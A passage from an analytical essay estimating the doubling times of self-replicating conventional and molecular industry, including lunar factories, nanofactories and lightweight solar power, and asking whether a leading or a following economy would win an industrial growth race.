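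Adding storage slows growth further. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a grid with solar panels and four hours of batteries supports growth of 0.45 a year, even at the lower prices expected for 2030. A reader objected that four hours is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. Binder has also sketched a much lighter, short-lived solar power system that would generate as much energy as it took to make within days, but industry does not yet produce some of its components at scale.

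### What carries over to space

Above the atmosphere near Earth, sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre continuously, roughly seven times the day-and-night average at a sunny site on the ground. A solar panel that took the same energy to make would generate that energy in about a seventh of the time. But most places on the Moon are dark half the time, and in the main asteroid belt, about 2.7 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, sunlight is only a seventh as strong, which cancels the advantage. Even if energy were free, the maximum growth rate in Binder's model would rise only to about 1.5 a year, or a doubling every five and a half months, because the supply of machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

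Poor ore would slow growth only moderately, because mining is a small part of the economy. When Binder multiplies the equipment needed to mine iron and several other metals by 20, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.64 a year. For copper, nickel, lead and zinc, the same change lowers it only to 0.75. Scarce metals that don't form concentrated ores are a bigger problem. Extracting copper from ordinary rock could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as extracting it from ore, and lunar soil contains very little copper. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and the NASA team had planned to use aluminium wire.

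Some of the American capital in Binder's calculation would have no use on the Moon, including water and sewage systems and $4.9 trillion of roads, about a seventh of the $34 trillion total. But a space industry would need equipment that American factories don't, such as the 12 tonnes of paving robots in NASA's seed. Much ordinary industry also depends on air, water, coal or oil, so engineers would have to replace many of the processes behind the American figures with ones that nobody has used on a large scale.

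The American figures also come from an economy with hundreds of specialised industries, each large enough to work efficiently. A 100-ton seed would have to do the work of all these industries with a few general-purpose machines, which would probably be less productive. The economy-wide doubling times therefore fit a large, established space industry better than a new one.

Distance would slow a space industry too. Deliveries on Earth take weeks, but a shipment between asteroids could take a year or more. If each new machine had to wait a year before starting work, a stock of machines that would otherwise double every year would double about every 19 months. Growth would be faster if the factories on each asteroid made most of what they needed.

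### Chips and other possible bottlenecks

One reader of Binder's work thought that cutting-edge chip production might be the main obstacle to doubling the economy's physical capital every year. Chipmaking is extremely complex and new plants take a long time to build, so spending more might not speed it up much. A chip shortage might appear only after several doublings.

Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that the economy can make up for slow construction by building more chip plants. If the plants take two years to come into use and the economy grows at 0.79 a year, the economy will be nearly five times as large when they open. It therefore has to commit about five times as large a share of its current resources to chip plants as it would if they opened at once. That would be manageable for a small industry, and in Binder's fastest-growing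 economy electronics accounts for 6.4 per cent of output and data centres for 0.5 per cent. Another reader suggested that factories could quickly make more of the older kinds of chip even if production of the most advanced ones grew slowly.

Binder and the critic disagree partly because Binder calculates how fast an economy can grow once it has the right mix of industries, whereas the critic was more concerned with scaling up today's chip industry. Binder acknowledged that the model's broad categories might hide a chip bottleneck, and that growth could slow for a while if AI needed a thousand times as much computing power as the model assumes.

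Chips are less of a problem for a space industry at first, because they are light enough to import. The computers in NASA's seed weigh 2.2 tonnes. At the same proportion, a 100,000-tonne industry would need about 2,200 tonnes of new computers to double. By then, it would have to make its own or depend on whoever controlled the supply from Earth.

Another objection is that some tasks may be hard to automate. Binder answers that if people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before workers run short, because people whose tasks are automated can move to the remaining ones. This argument is weaker for the Moon, which has no existing workforce, although people on Earth could operate some machines remotely.

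Vasco Grilo, who reposted the podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), thinks Binder has shown that such growth is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. This limitation matters less for a race in space than for a forecast of the world economy, since the race begins only if someone decides to build the machines. But it also applies to the doubling times, which are maximum rates for a well-run industry, so a real leader could grow much more slowly.

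### What engineers have demonstrated

As of December 2026, nobody has demonstrated a factory that can copy itself from raw materials, on Earth or in space. In August, Binder wrote that even the factories and machines needed to automate ordinary production did not yet exist.

The NASA team proposed four stages of demonstration. In the first, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from ready-made parts, and the copy would have to do the same to show that it had inherited the ability. In the second, the robot would also make other useful products. In the third, it would make its own parts from metal bars and sheets, and in the fourth it would start from ores and soil. Freitas and Gilbreath expected the last two stages to be much harder than the first two, because the robots would also have to make the machines that produce the parts and refine the materials.

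By 1981, according to Freitas and Zachary, engineers had made simple machines that could replicate in highly specialised surroundings. They also describe a Japanese plant, planned by Fujitsu Fanuc, where robots would make other robots with only 100 human supervisors. The company hoped to raise annual output from $70 million to $300 million in five years, which implies that output would double roughly every two and a half years. But a plant that makes robots still needs other industries to supply its metals and components.

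Lunar equipment is at an earlier stage. *Are self replicating machines feasible* starts from a 72-kilogram package for extracting water ice and making oxygen from lunar soil. Such a package is still far from closure.

### The estimates compared

The doubling times below are in calendar time and, except where the table says otherwise, assume that the industry reinvests all its output.

| Estimate | Basis | Doubling time |
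|---|---|---|
| Freitas and Gilbreath, separate lunar factories | Assumed replication time of one working year | 2 years |
| Freitas and Gilbreath, cooperating lunar factories | Same assumption, with every factory helping to build the next | About 17 months |
| Solar power satellite review, 1980 | Planned growth of six doublings in under two years | Less than 4 months |
| Metzger and colleagues, 12 tonnes landed | Average over about 20 years | About 5½ years |
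| Metzger and colleagues, 41 tonnes launched | Average, if growth also takes 20 years | About 2 years |
| Armstrong and Sandberg | Five-year construction delay for each collector | Depends on energy payback time |
| Forethought | Factory values and robot wages | About 1 year |
| Binder, 2017 production methods | American input-output tables, with construction delays | 9 to 14 months |
| Binder, 2017 methods with moderate saving | Same tables, with a little under half of output consumed | 15 to 26 months |
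| Binder, methods for cheap labour | Existing and historical production methods | 4 to 8 months |
| Binder, present solar panels | Input-output model in which solar panels supply all power | About 17 months |

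## Molecular manufacturing and the physical limits on doubling time

Conventional industry might double in about a year, but engineers have published designs for molecular machines that would copy themselves in 15 minutes to about a day. Those times apply to machines that receive purified chemicals and power from outside. An industry in space would have to produce both, and collecting the energy would probably take much longer than assembling the machines.

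### Why small machines work faster

If a factory robot's arm were a tenth as long and its hand moved at the same speed, each movement would take a tenth of the time. If the parts it handles shrank in the same proportion, the arm would handle its own weight in parts ten times as fast. In *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, the engineer Eric Drexler extends this rule to machinery a million times smaller than an ordinary factory's. Each kilogram of it could process material about a million times as fast.

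A whole factory doesn't gain that much, because large products still need large arms for the last steps. Drexler concludes that a complete molecular factory would produce about as much per kilogram of machinery as the final assembly line of a conventional one. That would still be a big improvement, because most of a conventional industry's machinery makes materials and parts.

Freitas and Merkle describe an idealised factory in which each stage joins eight blocks into one block twice as wide. Thirty stages turn one-nanometre blocks into a one-metre product. If the last stage takes 100 seconds, the smaller machines in the previous stage take 50 seconds per block, so four of them can supply the eight blocks in time. The factory fills about 16 cubic metres and produces a cubic metre every 100 seconds, so it could copy itself in about half an hour.

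Such a factory takes longer to copy itself as it gets larger. Adding a stage makes it eight times as heavy but only four times as productive, so it needs twice as long to produce its own mass. Drawing on an analysis by J. Storrs Hall, Freitas and Merkle explain that replication time rises with the cube root of mass. A one-kilogram factory that copied itself in an hour would take almost two days if scaled up to 100 tonnes. But 100,000 one-kilogram factories working side by side could still copy themselves in an hour, so a fast-growing industry would multiply its small factories first and build large ones at the end.

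Small machines also have more surface area for their weight. Forethought points out that this lets them absorb materials faster, and they can take in power and shed heat more easily too. The advantage lasts only while the machines are spread out. In a heap, the outer machines block the inner ones, and the heap cools no better than a single large machine.

Shrinking the machines does not speed up several other steps. Separating a kilogram of aluminium from its oxygen takes at least as much energy in a small plant as in a large one. A square metre of ground receives the same sunlight, and ore has to travel just as far. Chemistry also limits the speed of some processes. Refiners take about a week to purify copper by depositing it from solution, because a stronger current produces branching crystals. Furnaces become less efficient as they shrink, because they have more surface to lose heat through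 relative to their contents.

### A machine shop shrunk fivefold

One engineer's design for a self-copying machine shop falls between the two generations. It uses ordinary machine tools at a fifth of their normal size, so a shop that would fill 125 cubic metres fits into one cubic metre. The engineer estimates from machine tool prices that a human machinist would need about a year to build everything in a full-size shop. Shrinking the tools divides that time by five, and working day and night divides it by another four. Clumsy robot arms then double it, to about five weeks.

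The five-week estimate assumes that the shop starts with steel castings and finished electronics. Steel makes up 92 per cent of the inputs by weight and lubricants 6 per cent. Each copy would also need about a kilogram of other supplies from elsewhere, including the electronics. Critics of the proposal replied that these supplies are the hard part, and that a real shop uses up many alloys and cutting tools. The engineer answered that hardened steel can cut softer steel, as it did before modern tool materials existed, and that a simple shop can manage with few alloys.

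The box also draws three kilowatts the whole time, so making a 50-kilogram copy takes about 2,500 kilowatt-hours, or 50 per kilogram, not counting the energy used to make the steel.

### Published replication times for molecular systems

Drexler published a general replicator design in 1986 and two more specific systems in 1992, all of which Freitas and Merkle describe. Chris Phoenix's *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003) works out a tabletop factory in more detail.

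| Design | Time to make a copy | Feedstock | Power | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's replicator, 1986 | 1,000 seconds | Prepared chemicals in a bottle | Chemical fuel | 1 in a trillion steps (from his 1991 book) |
| Drexler's minimal assembler, 1992 | About a day | Specially made molecules with disposable handles | Pressure pulses through the surrounding liquid | At worst 1 in 100 million |
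| Drexler's desktop factory, 1992 | About an hour | Small organic molecules in solution | Losses a small multiple of those in ordinary chemical processing | About 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| Phoenix's nanofactory, 2003 | 9 to 12 hours | Simple carbon and hydrogen compounds, not yet chosen | About 200 kilowatts | Spare machines replace those that radiation damages |

Drexler calculated the 1,000-second figure by dividing the number of atoms in a replicator by the number it could place each second. He counted fewer than 150 million atoms in its parts and rounded this up to a billion to be safe. He assumed that it could place a million atoms a second, about the rate at which the fastest enzymes process molecules. With a doubling every 1,000 seconds, one replicator would become 68 billion in ten hours.

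The minimal assembler is much slower because it performs only about 200 operations a second. Chemists would have to attach a handle of several dozen atoms to every feedstock molecule, and Freitas and Merkle note that the discarded handles would take up more space than the product. Whenever the assemblers doubled in number, the conventional chemical plants that supply them would have to double their output too. Errors would also matter, because an assembler contains about 20 million atoms. If each operation placed one atom at the worst error rate Drexler allowed, nearly one copy in five would contain a mistake.

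Drexler's desktop factory weighs about a kilogram and makes a kilogram of products an hour. As Freitas and Merkle say, it could copy itself in an hour only if it could make all its own components.

Phoenix's proposed nanofactory would weigh about nine kilograms and make four kilograms in a three-hour cycle. It would need two or three cycles to make its own weight, plus one to replace parts spoiled by background radiation. Radiation would ruin about ten billion microscopic blocks each cycle, so the four smallest stages of assembly have nine units for every eight they need. Phoenix extrapolated the three-hour cycle from an earlier assembler design by Merkle, which would place a billion atoms in 28 hours and could run ten times faster with better controls. Phoenix calls this estimate "plausible, though not defensible". Growing a full factory from a single assembler would take about 40 days if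 every intermediate design worked the first time.

The blogger selenite0 thinks Phoenix's basic design could work, but only with a lot of supporting infrastructure, and that it could not duplicate itself that fast. Freitas (2006), in *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, assumes a similar rate. He imagines a ten-kilogram household machine that makes a kilogram an hour from piped acetylene or propane, so it could produce its own weight in ten hours. He also expects manufacturers and governments to stop such machines from copying themselves.

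All these designs leave out the mines, refineries and power stations. They also use a lot of energy. Phoenix allows 140 kilowatt-hours for each kilogram of product, nearly three times as much as the shrunken machine shop uses. A nanofactory would save time but not necessarily energy.

### Bacteria, flies and rats

Living things show that fast replication is possible. Freitas and Merkle compared 126 species with nine artificial systems, some built and some only proposed, and fitted a trend line to the results. If $M$ is a replicator's mass in kilograms, its replication time in seconds is roughly

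$$t = 1.78 \times 10^{7}\, M^{1/4}.$$

Replication time scales with about the fourth root of mass, so a replicator 10,000 times lighter copies itself about ten times as fast. The formula gives 53 minutes for a typical bacterium and ten years for a 100-tonne factory. NASA's lunar design assumes a replication time of one year, ten times faster than the trend, although Freitas and Merkle describe it as close to the line on a chart that spans nearly 20 powers of ten in mass.

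They think that molecular replicators could eventually be 10 to 100 times as efficient as organisms of the same size. But the assembler they designed would have to replicate at least a thousand times faster to match biology. Replication time depends not only on a machine's mass but also on how many parts it has and how much it must process its raw materials. For example, a small LEGO robot that other researchers built is comparatively simple and copies itself unusually quickly.

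Some bacteria populations double in hours, but bacteria may be too simple to build complex machines, so Forethought looks at animals whose abilities might be closer to an industry's. Fruit flies have brains, and their populations can double in days under ideal conditions. Rats are stronger and more capable, and their populations take about six weeks to double. From these examples, Forethought suggests that the fastest possible doubling time for a replicating industry is days or weeks.

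Animals have an advantage over miners because their food consists of compounds that other organisms have already made. One critic of Forethought's estimate put the energy needed to use such compounds at around one megajoule per kilogram, compared with about 100 for industrial machinery made from ores. In *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, Szabo makes the same point about bacteria, which depend on the food web around them. He suggests that the simplest self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which replicates slowly, and he suspects a basic trade-off between generality and speed.

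Plants and algae are a partial answer to this objection, because they build themselves from sunlight, water, carbon dioxide and dissolved salts. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, doubles in 1.3 to 4.5 days, and the fastest algae double in a couple of hours. But air and water bring them these ingredients, whereas a factory on an asteroid must crush and melt rock. Algae also don't smelt metal or send electricity across a continent. Duckweed and algae show that a solar-powered replicator can double in hours or days when it has little to build and nothing to transport.

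### How fast a power system can reproduce

An industry cannot double faster than its energy supply. Binder designed a lightweight solar power system to find out how fast that supply could grow with ordinary manufacturing methods.

The solar panel in this design is a plastic film that workers or robots roll out and staple to the ground. It weighs 100 grams per square metre and needs to last only one year instead of 25, because most panels are new in an economy that doubles every few weeks. Its light-absorbing layers are a thousandth of a millimetre thick in total. Most of the energy used to make the panel goes into the plastic sheets and moisture barriers. At a sunny site, each square metre delivers about 40 watts averaged over day and night, so it generates the 4.1 megajoules used to make it in a little over a day. Local cables and converters raise this to 1.7 days. With batteries for the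 night and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, it is 10.4 days.

The factories that make all this equipment also take energy to build. An aluminium smelter has to run for 16 days before the energy embodied in its metal equals the energy embodied in the smelter. The smelter's embodied energy is negligible if it works for decades. But if the economy grows at a continuous rate of 10 per cent a day, the average smelter is ten days old, and its embodied energy adds 160 per cent to the energy needed to make the metal it has produced so far.

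In general, if the economy grows at a rate $g$, the average age of its equipment is $1/g$. Suppose that one step in making the power system adds $a$ days to the payback time when the machinery is free, and that the machinery for this step breaks even after $b$ days. The step then adds $a(1 + bg)$ days. Adding up all the steps gives a total payback time of $\tau + cg$, where $\tau$ is the sum of the $a$ terms and $c$ is the sum of the products $ab$. The growth rate cannot exceed the reciprocal of the payback time, so the fastest possible rate satisfies

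$$g\,(\tau + cg) = 1.$$

For the system with batteries and a long transmission line, $\tau$ is 10.4 days and $c$ is 154 days$^2$. These values give a growth rate of about 5.4 per cent a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Delays in processing materials and building factories lengthen the doubling time to 16 days.

| Binder's power system | Payback time if factories are free | Shortest doubling time | Shortest doubling time with construction delays |
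|---|---|---|---|
| Local use, no storage | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Local use, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km of transmission, no storage | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km of transmission, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

When Binder adds transport delays of up to 12 days at every link in the supply chain, the shortest doubling times are still between about ten days and a month. The estimate relies on some unproven components, including a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests and would need to last a year. Because the energy needed is spread over many materials, one underperforming component would probably not change the result much.

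More seriously, these limits apply only to energy. Binder expects mining and smelting to keep up, but thinks robots, vehicles and chips might not. With today's equipment, machine tool makers alone need 29 days of output to replace their industry's capital, including the capital their suppliers use. To approach a two-week doubling time, engineers would have to redesign most other industries as radically as Binder has redesigned the power supply.

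Molecular manufacturing would help most with complicated machinery, since a nanofactory takes about as long to make a computer as a plain block of the same weight. It would help much less with energy. A battery's chemical bonds limit how much energy it can store and determine how much energy it takes to make. A wire's resistance doesn't depend on how it was made. Binder therefore expects a molecular industry that stores power overnight and sends it long distances to take weeks to double. If it did everything locally, the thickness of the solar panels would be the main constraint, and Binder cannot rule out doubling times of several days.

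Phoenix's nanofactory draws about 200 kilowatts, which would take 5,000 square metres of Binder's film to supply. The film would weigh 500 kilograms, more than 50 times as much as the factory. The nanofactory produces four kilograms every three hours, so it would need 16 days to make the film and a copy of itself. If every new piece started work as soon as it was made, the combined system would double about every 11 days, or more slowly if it also had to make batteries.

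Ordinary factories could make the same film with about a twelfth of the energy, so the owner would do better to keep the nanofactory for complicated parts. The nanofactory might contribute most to the power supply by making a thinner film. The light-absorbing layers account for only about 5 of the film's 100 grams per square metre. If the film weighed 10 grams per square metre, the nanofactory and its film would double in a little over a day, but such a thin film would have to survive in use.

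### Constant sunlight in orbit

A solar panel in a permanently sunlit orbit needs no energy storage and gets about seven times as much light as it would on the ground. Cables and converters are also used more fully because the load is steady, whereas on the ground they have to be large enough for the noon peak but sit idle at night.

Applying these changes to Binder's local system gives the following energy costs for each watt of average power:

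| Component | On the ground, with storage | In constant sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Solar film | 0.138 megajoules | 0.015 megajoules |
| Cables and converters | 0.065 megajoules | 0.010 megajoules |
| Storage | 0.166 megajoules | None |
| Payback time if factories are free | 4.3 days | About 7 hours |

The energy needed per watt falls to about a sixth of that for Binder's local system without storage. The doubling time falls much less, because constant sunlight doesn't make a smelter or a film factory any easier to build. If $c$ falls in proportion to the energy, from 77 to about 13 days squared, the growth equation gives a doubling time of 2.6 days. Construction delays like those on the ground, which average about eight days, raise this to about five days, compared with nine for the equivalent ground system.

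A space industry could leave out the film's moisture barrier and the steel staples that hold it down in the wind, which together account for a third of the energy needed to make it. But it would need another source of carbon and hydrogen for the plastic, which on Earth is made from oil and gas. It would also have to radiate its waste heat into space. At room temperature, a two-sided radiator sheds at most about 900 watts per square metre, so Phoenix's nanofactory would need at least 220 square metres of radiator. Its solar film would shrink from 5,000 square metres to about 740, and the factory and film together could double in just under two days. This estimate leaves out the weight of the radiator and of the equipment for mining and refining feedstock.

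These gains apply only near Earth's distance from the Sun and where darkness doesn't last long. In the main asteroid belt, weaker sunlight cancels the advantage of the panels but not the saving on storage. On most of the Moon, batteries of Binder's type that could power a factory through the two-week night would take eight weeks to deliver as much energy as was used to make them, so it would be better to shut the factory down until sunrise.

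### Whether molecular manufacturing is possible

In 2001, the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley raised two objections to molecular manufacturing. He argued that a mechanical hand would need several fingers to control all the atoms around a reaction, but there would be no room for them, and that the atoms would stick to the fingers. According to the encyclopaedia article *Molecular assembler*, Smalley thought these problems ruled out assemblers that place atoms one at a time, and Drexler and several colleagues published a reply the same year.

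Drexler answered that his machines don't need fingers. An arm would carry a reactive molecule to the right spot, where an ordinary chemical reaction would bond it in place. Ribosomes, which build proteins in living cells, already join molecules in a programmed sequence. Smalley replied that biological machinery works in water and cannot make metals or silicon crystals, so it doesn't show that a dry factory for hard materials is possible.

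Drexler relies on calculation to bridge that gap. In his designs, stiff parts at room temperature would typically shake by a tenth or less of the distance that would spoil a reaction, so errors would be extremely rare. In the 2003 debate with Smalley, which Freitas and Merkle quote, he argued that progress required a coordinated engineering programme because separate science projects would not add up to a working system. Szabo raises a different doubt, that diamond-like materials allow so few designs that perhaps no arrangement of, say, ten million carbon atoms could copy itself in practice.

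In its 2006 review of federal nanotechnology research, the US National Research Council accepted that engineers could calculate how such systems might perform. But it concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speeds, error rates and efficiencies they would reach, and it recommended funding experiments that could connect the theory to practice. In his later summary, Drexler mentions that the Council reviewed his analysis but leaves out this reservation. Doubling time depends on speed and error rate, so the published replication times should count as design targets, even if Smalley was wrong about the chemistry.

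Experiments are a long way from those targets. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, a 2024 assessment of Drexler's main technical book, mentions that researchers have removed single silicon atoms from a surface and deposited others at 78 kelvin (about −195°C). A probe that placed one atom per second would take about 32 years to place the billion atoms of Drexler's 1986 replicator. As of December 2026, nobody has built either a nanofactory or an assembler that can make all its own parts.

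### The size of the gap

A molecular industry that doubled every three or four days would grow about a hundred times as fast as conventional factories that double once a year. Based on the machines' replication times alone, the ratio would be far larger, about 900 for a nanofactory that copies itself in ten hours and more than 30,000 for Drexler's 1986 replicator. An industry could reach those ratios only if someone else kept doubling its supplies of feedstock and power just as quickly.

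The gap is much smaller if the leader has already rebuilt its conventional industry for speed. If its factories double every ten days to a month, the molecular industry doubles only about three to nine times as fast. If the molecular industry also has to store power and transmit it over long distances, it may have no energy advantage. But it may be hard for conventional factories to make robots and chips fast enough to double within a month. If complicated machinery kept their doubling time at two months, the molecular industry would double about 17 times as fast.

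Even a fourfold difference in doubling time can decide a race when both doubling times are short. A follower that doubles every four days would catch a leader 1,024 times its size in about 40 days if the leader doubled yearly, and in about 53 days if the leader doubled every 16 days. In the second case, the leader would grow about tenfold before being caught, so the follower would have to grow about 10,000-fold and would need about ten times as much material as in the first case.

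A follower might not need molecular manufacturing. Cutting the doubling time from one year to 16 days is a 23-fold improvement, while cutting it from 16 days to four is only a fourfold one. If cheap solar film and compact, short-lived factories could let a whole industry double every 16 days, a follower that used them would overtake the leader, whose industry doubles yearly, in about five and a half months.

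## Whether the leader gets the new machines first

The leader would also want machines that double every few days or weeks, and it would start looking for them with more money, factories and experience than the follower. But skill at designing a new replicator may have little to do with how much machinery a country has already built, and the owner of a profitable old technology sometimes has less reason to look for a new one.

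### Learning from production

If a leader is 1,024 times as large as its follower and puts a tenth of one per cent of its output into research, its research budget is about equal to the follower's entire output. It can build test plants that the follower could never build, and run many of them side by side. This advantage matters less while space industries are young, because most of the research would happen on Earth. A rich state with no factories in space could easily outspend a small company that has a few thousand tonnes of them.

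Producers also learn by producing. An experience curve describes how the cost of a product falls as the total quantity ever made rises. If the cost halves each time cumulative production doubles $n$ times, then the cost $C$ once producers have made $X$ units is

$$C = C_0\left(\frac{X}{X_0}\right)^{-1/n}.$$

When machines build machines, halving the cost of a robot lets the same factories make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar use this rule in their note for Forethought. They found no trustworthy data for robots, so they collected published figures for other industries.

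| Industry | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |

The investment firm ARK Invest estimates that the stock of robots doubles once before its growth rate doubles, but it doesn't publish its data. Davidson and Hadshar treat computer chips as an outlier and conclude that the number of doublings is probably between one and five. If it is three, an industry that starts by doubling once a year would double every six months once it was eight times as large, and every three months once it was 64 times as large.

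Suppose the leader's first machines doubled once a year, its industry has since grown 1,024-fold (ten doublings), and it learned only from its own production. If its growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the stock, the industry now doubles about every five weeks. If the growth rate doubles after every five, the industry now doubles every three months. A follower that started with a copy of the leader's first design would still double once a year. Molecular machines that double every three or four days would outpace the leader in both cases. If the growth rate doubled after every doubling of the stock, the leader's industry would now double every nine hours, but no conventional power system could generate as much energy in that time as was used to build it.

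The leader's experience is also mostly with the old generation of machines. An engineer learns little about placing molecules from running furnaces and lathes on an asteroid, and nobody gains experience with molecular machines until somebody builds them. But the leader's experience in mining, refining and solar power would keep its value, because a molecular industry would need all three and they might well limit its growth.

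### Growth that accelerates with size

In an essay for Forethought on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Davidson works out what happens to a lead when larger economies grow faster. If an economy's growth rate is proportional to its output $Y$, then

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = kY^2,$$

where $k$ measures how strongly size speeds up growth. Dividing by $Y^2$ and integrating gives $1/Y(t) = 1/Y_0 - kt$, or

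$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}.$$

Take two economies that don't trade or share technology, with outputs of 2 and 1, and let $k$ be 0.1. At first, the larger grows at 20 per cent a year and the smaller at 10 per cent.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |
| 4.9 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

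The formula makes the larger economy infinite in year five, so the formula must fail before then. The smaller economy would only just have doubled by that point. It follows the same path as the larger one, five years behind, but the growth rate rises as an economy gets bigger, so the ratio between the two widens even though the lag stays the same. Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would have stayed constant.

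Better machines mean a higher value of $k$. When growth accelerates with size, a small improvement in $k$ is not enough for a follower to overtake. The smaller economy in this example overtakes the larger one only if its $k$ is more than twice as high, so that it grows faster from the start. Under exponential growth, any improvement in doubling time would eventually let it overtake.

In Davidson's equation, the growth rate doubles every time output does, which is the fast end of the range that he and Hadshar give for robots. If the growth rate doubled only after three doublings of output, the same two economies would take nearly 19 years instead of four and a half to reach a ratio of eleven to one, and the larger one would have to grow about a hundredfold instead of tenfold. With this slower acceleration, a leader is more likely to run into physical limits before its lead becomes overwhelming.

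Followers can also form a trading bloc, which would grow more like a single economy. If three economies with an output of 1 each combined against a leader with an output of 2, they would initially grow at 30 per cent a year, and after two and a half years they would produce three times as much as the leader. To outgrow everyone else in this way, a leader has to begin with more than half of total output. The United States has about a quarter of world output, but together with its allies it already has more than half. A single country might also reach more than half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent.

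A bloc's members might hesitate to use this power, because the same thing could happen to them next. If 51 out of 100 equal partners outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later break away and outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a government could stop its own country from splitting.

In space, followers could pool designs more easily than parts. They could transmit a better refinery design to every asteroid within hours, while a shipment might take a year. So pooling would help most with researching a new generation of replicators, and least with building the machines once the design was ready.

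### Designing with AI

If AI systems did most of the research, the size of a country's industry might matter much less. A small producer with the best AI could design the new machines first and learn more from each one it built.

Davidson considers an extreme case, in which one AI company tries to outgrow the rest of the world. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. The company acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months before its rivals get equally good AI. If its capital doubles every month, it ends up with $512 trillion. This assumes that the rest of the world doesn't grow. If everyone else's capital doubled once a year, the company would need almost nine and a half months to overtake them. Davidson thought this outcome was plausible but unlikely, because he expected the first automated factories to double in about a year. He later judged it more plausible,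 because the company would have much better AI by the time the race to build factories began.

The company would also need help from existing manufacturers. In the discussion after the essay, Davidson gave the example of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. If the AI leader offered poor terms, ASML could wait six months and work with the runner-up instead. One reader thought the AI leader would get around this, for instance by buying ASML or hiring its staff. Davidson replied that the leader would still need many months to replicate ASML's factories, which contain several years' output from its suppliers.

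### Whether discoveries leak

Davidson thinks the most serious objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the world is that laggards can copy the leader's technology. For example, OpenAI announced its o1 model with a graph showing how performance improved with computing power, and that graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also buy a chip or a robot and take it apart to see how it works.

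A government could try to stop the technology from spreading abroad, but it would have to block sales its own companies wanted to make. Davidson expects AI companies to sell their services to foreign factories, since most of the world's workers and machines are outside any one country. American AI might then show German workers how to build better robots in German factories, so the new machines would be in Germany from the start. He concludes that containing the technology would take a large and well-coordinated effort.

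Replicators would be especially hard to contain. Unlike a stolen chip, a stolen machine that can make all its own parts could be used to make as many copies as the thief wanted. A machine that depends on imported components would be safer to sell, because its maker could withhold those components.

One reader replied that leaks happen at human speed. If AI made a country's research a hundred times as fast, its rivals would still need months to buy a product, take it apart and work out how to make it. By then the product would be obsolete. A six-month lead would equal about 50 years of research at the ordinary pace. Spying would also become harder, because AI systems would hold the important secrets and no human employee would know them. The reader thought that a country with a few months' head start could outgrow all the others, unless they attacked it or cut off its trade.

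Davidson answered that the other countries would have AI too, and that AI that speeds up invention should also speed up copying, since copiers have better clues to start from. The reader agreed that this would be true if the other countries' AI were about as good as the leader's, but expected it to be well behind during the months that mattered. Davidson accepted that reverse engineering might then be too slow. He also thought the strongest argument for the leader was that it might prolong its monopoly by sabotaging its rivals' AI projects.

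Leaks can also help the leader. If the follower invents the new machines, a leak lets the leader adopt them sooner. A follower with a new replicator therefore has as much reason for secrecy as a leader does, but it probably has a smaller security service.

### Losing the AI race and winning the industrial one

Davidson's answer to the reader implies that a state that lost the AI race could still win the industrial one if factories had years of growth left when rapid improvement in AI software ran out. The countries that were behind would then catch up in AI. The reader expected the two races to overlap, so that the AI leader would already have more than half of the world's useful capital by the time the others caught up.

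The disagreement is largely about doubling times. Suppose one state gets advanced AI six months before its rival and immediately starts building a new generation of replicators. The rival has ten times as much industry, so when it switches six months later, it can start with ten times as many new machines as the AI leader started with. If the new machines double every three months, the AI leader's stock has grown only fourfold by then, and the rival starts with two and a half times as many as the leader has. If they double every month, the leader's stock has grown 64-fold, and the rival starts with less than a sixth as many. Davidson thought it was hard to know whether physical capital would double in under three months so soon after the software race ended.

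The larger side also learns faster once it has the same AI. In its next doubling it will build more machines than the smaller side has ever built, so it will move further down the experience curve. Davidson first used this argument against the AI company, then noticed a weakness in it. The company would have gone through many successive doublings and could have improved its design after each, while its rivals would build their machines all at once, with fewer chances to correct mistakes.

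### Who has more reason to innovate

Economists have studied a narrower version of this problem, in which an established firm and a newcomer compete to invent a better technology. Their models differ mainly in their assumptions about what the winner gains and how research works. Gilbert surveys the main results in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006).

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow identified what economists now call the replacement effect. Suppose a monopolist earns $60 billion from its old machines, and anyone who owned the new ones would earn $100 billion and make the old ones worthless. A newcomer would gain the full $100 billion by inventing the new machines, but the monopolist would gain only $40 billion, because the new profit would replace the old. Arrow assumed that the monopolist faced no competition, even from someone else's invention, and that the inventor could exclude imitators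 completely and permanently.

Neither assumption fits rival space industries well. If a follower is developing faster machines, the leader can't protect its old income by waiting. The effect also depends on the leader's aims. A company that sells platinum or electricity to a limited market may have little use for machines that would flood it. A state that wants as much industrial capacity as possible can add new machines to its old ones and lose only the resources it spends on them.

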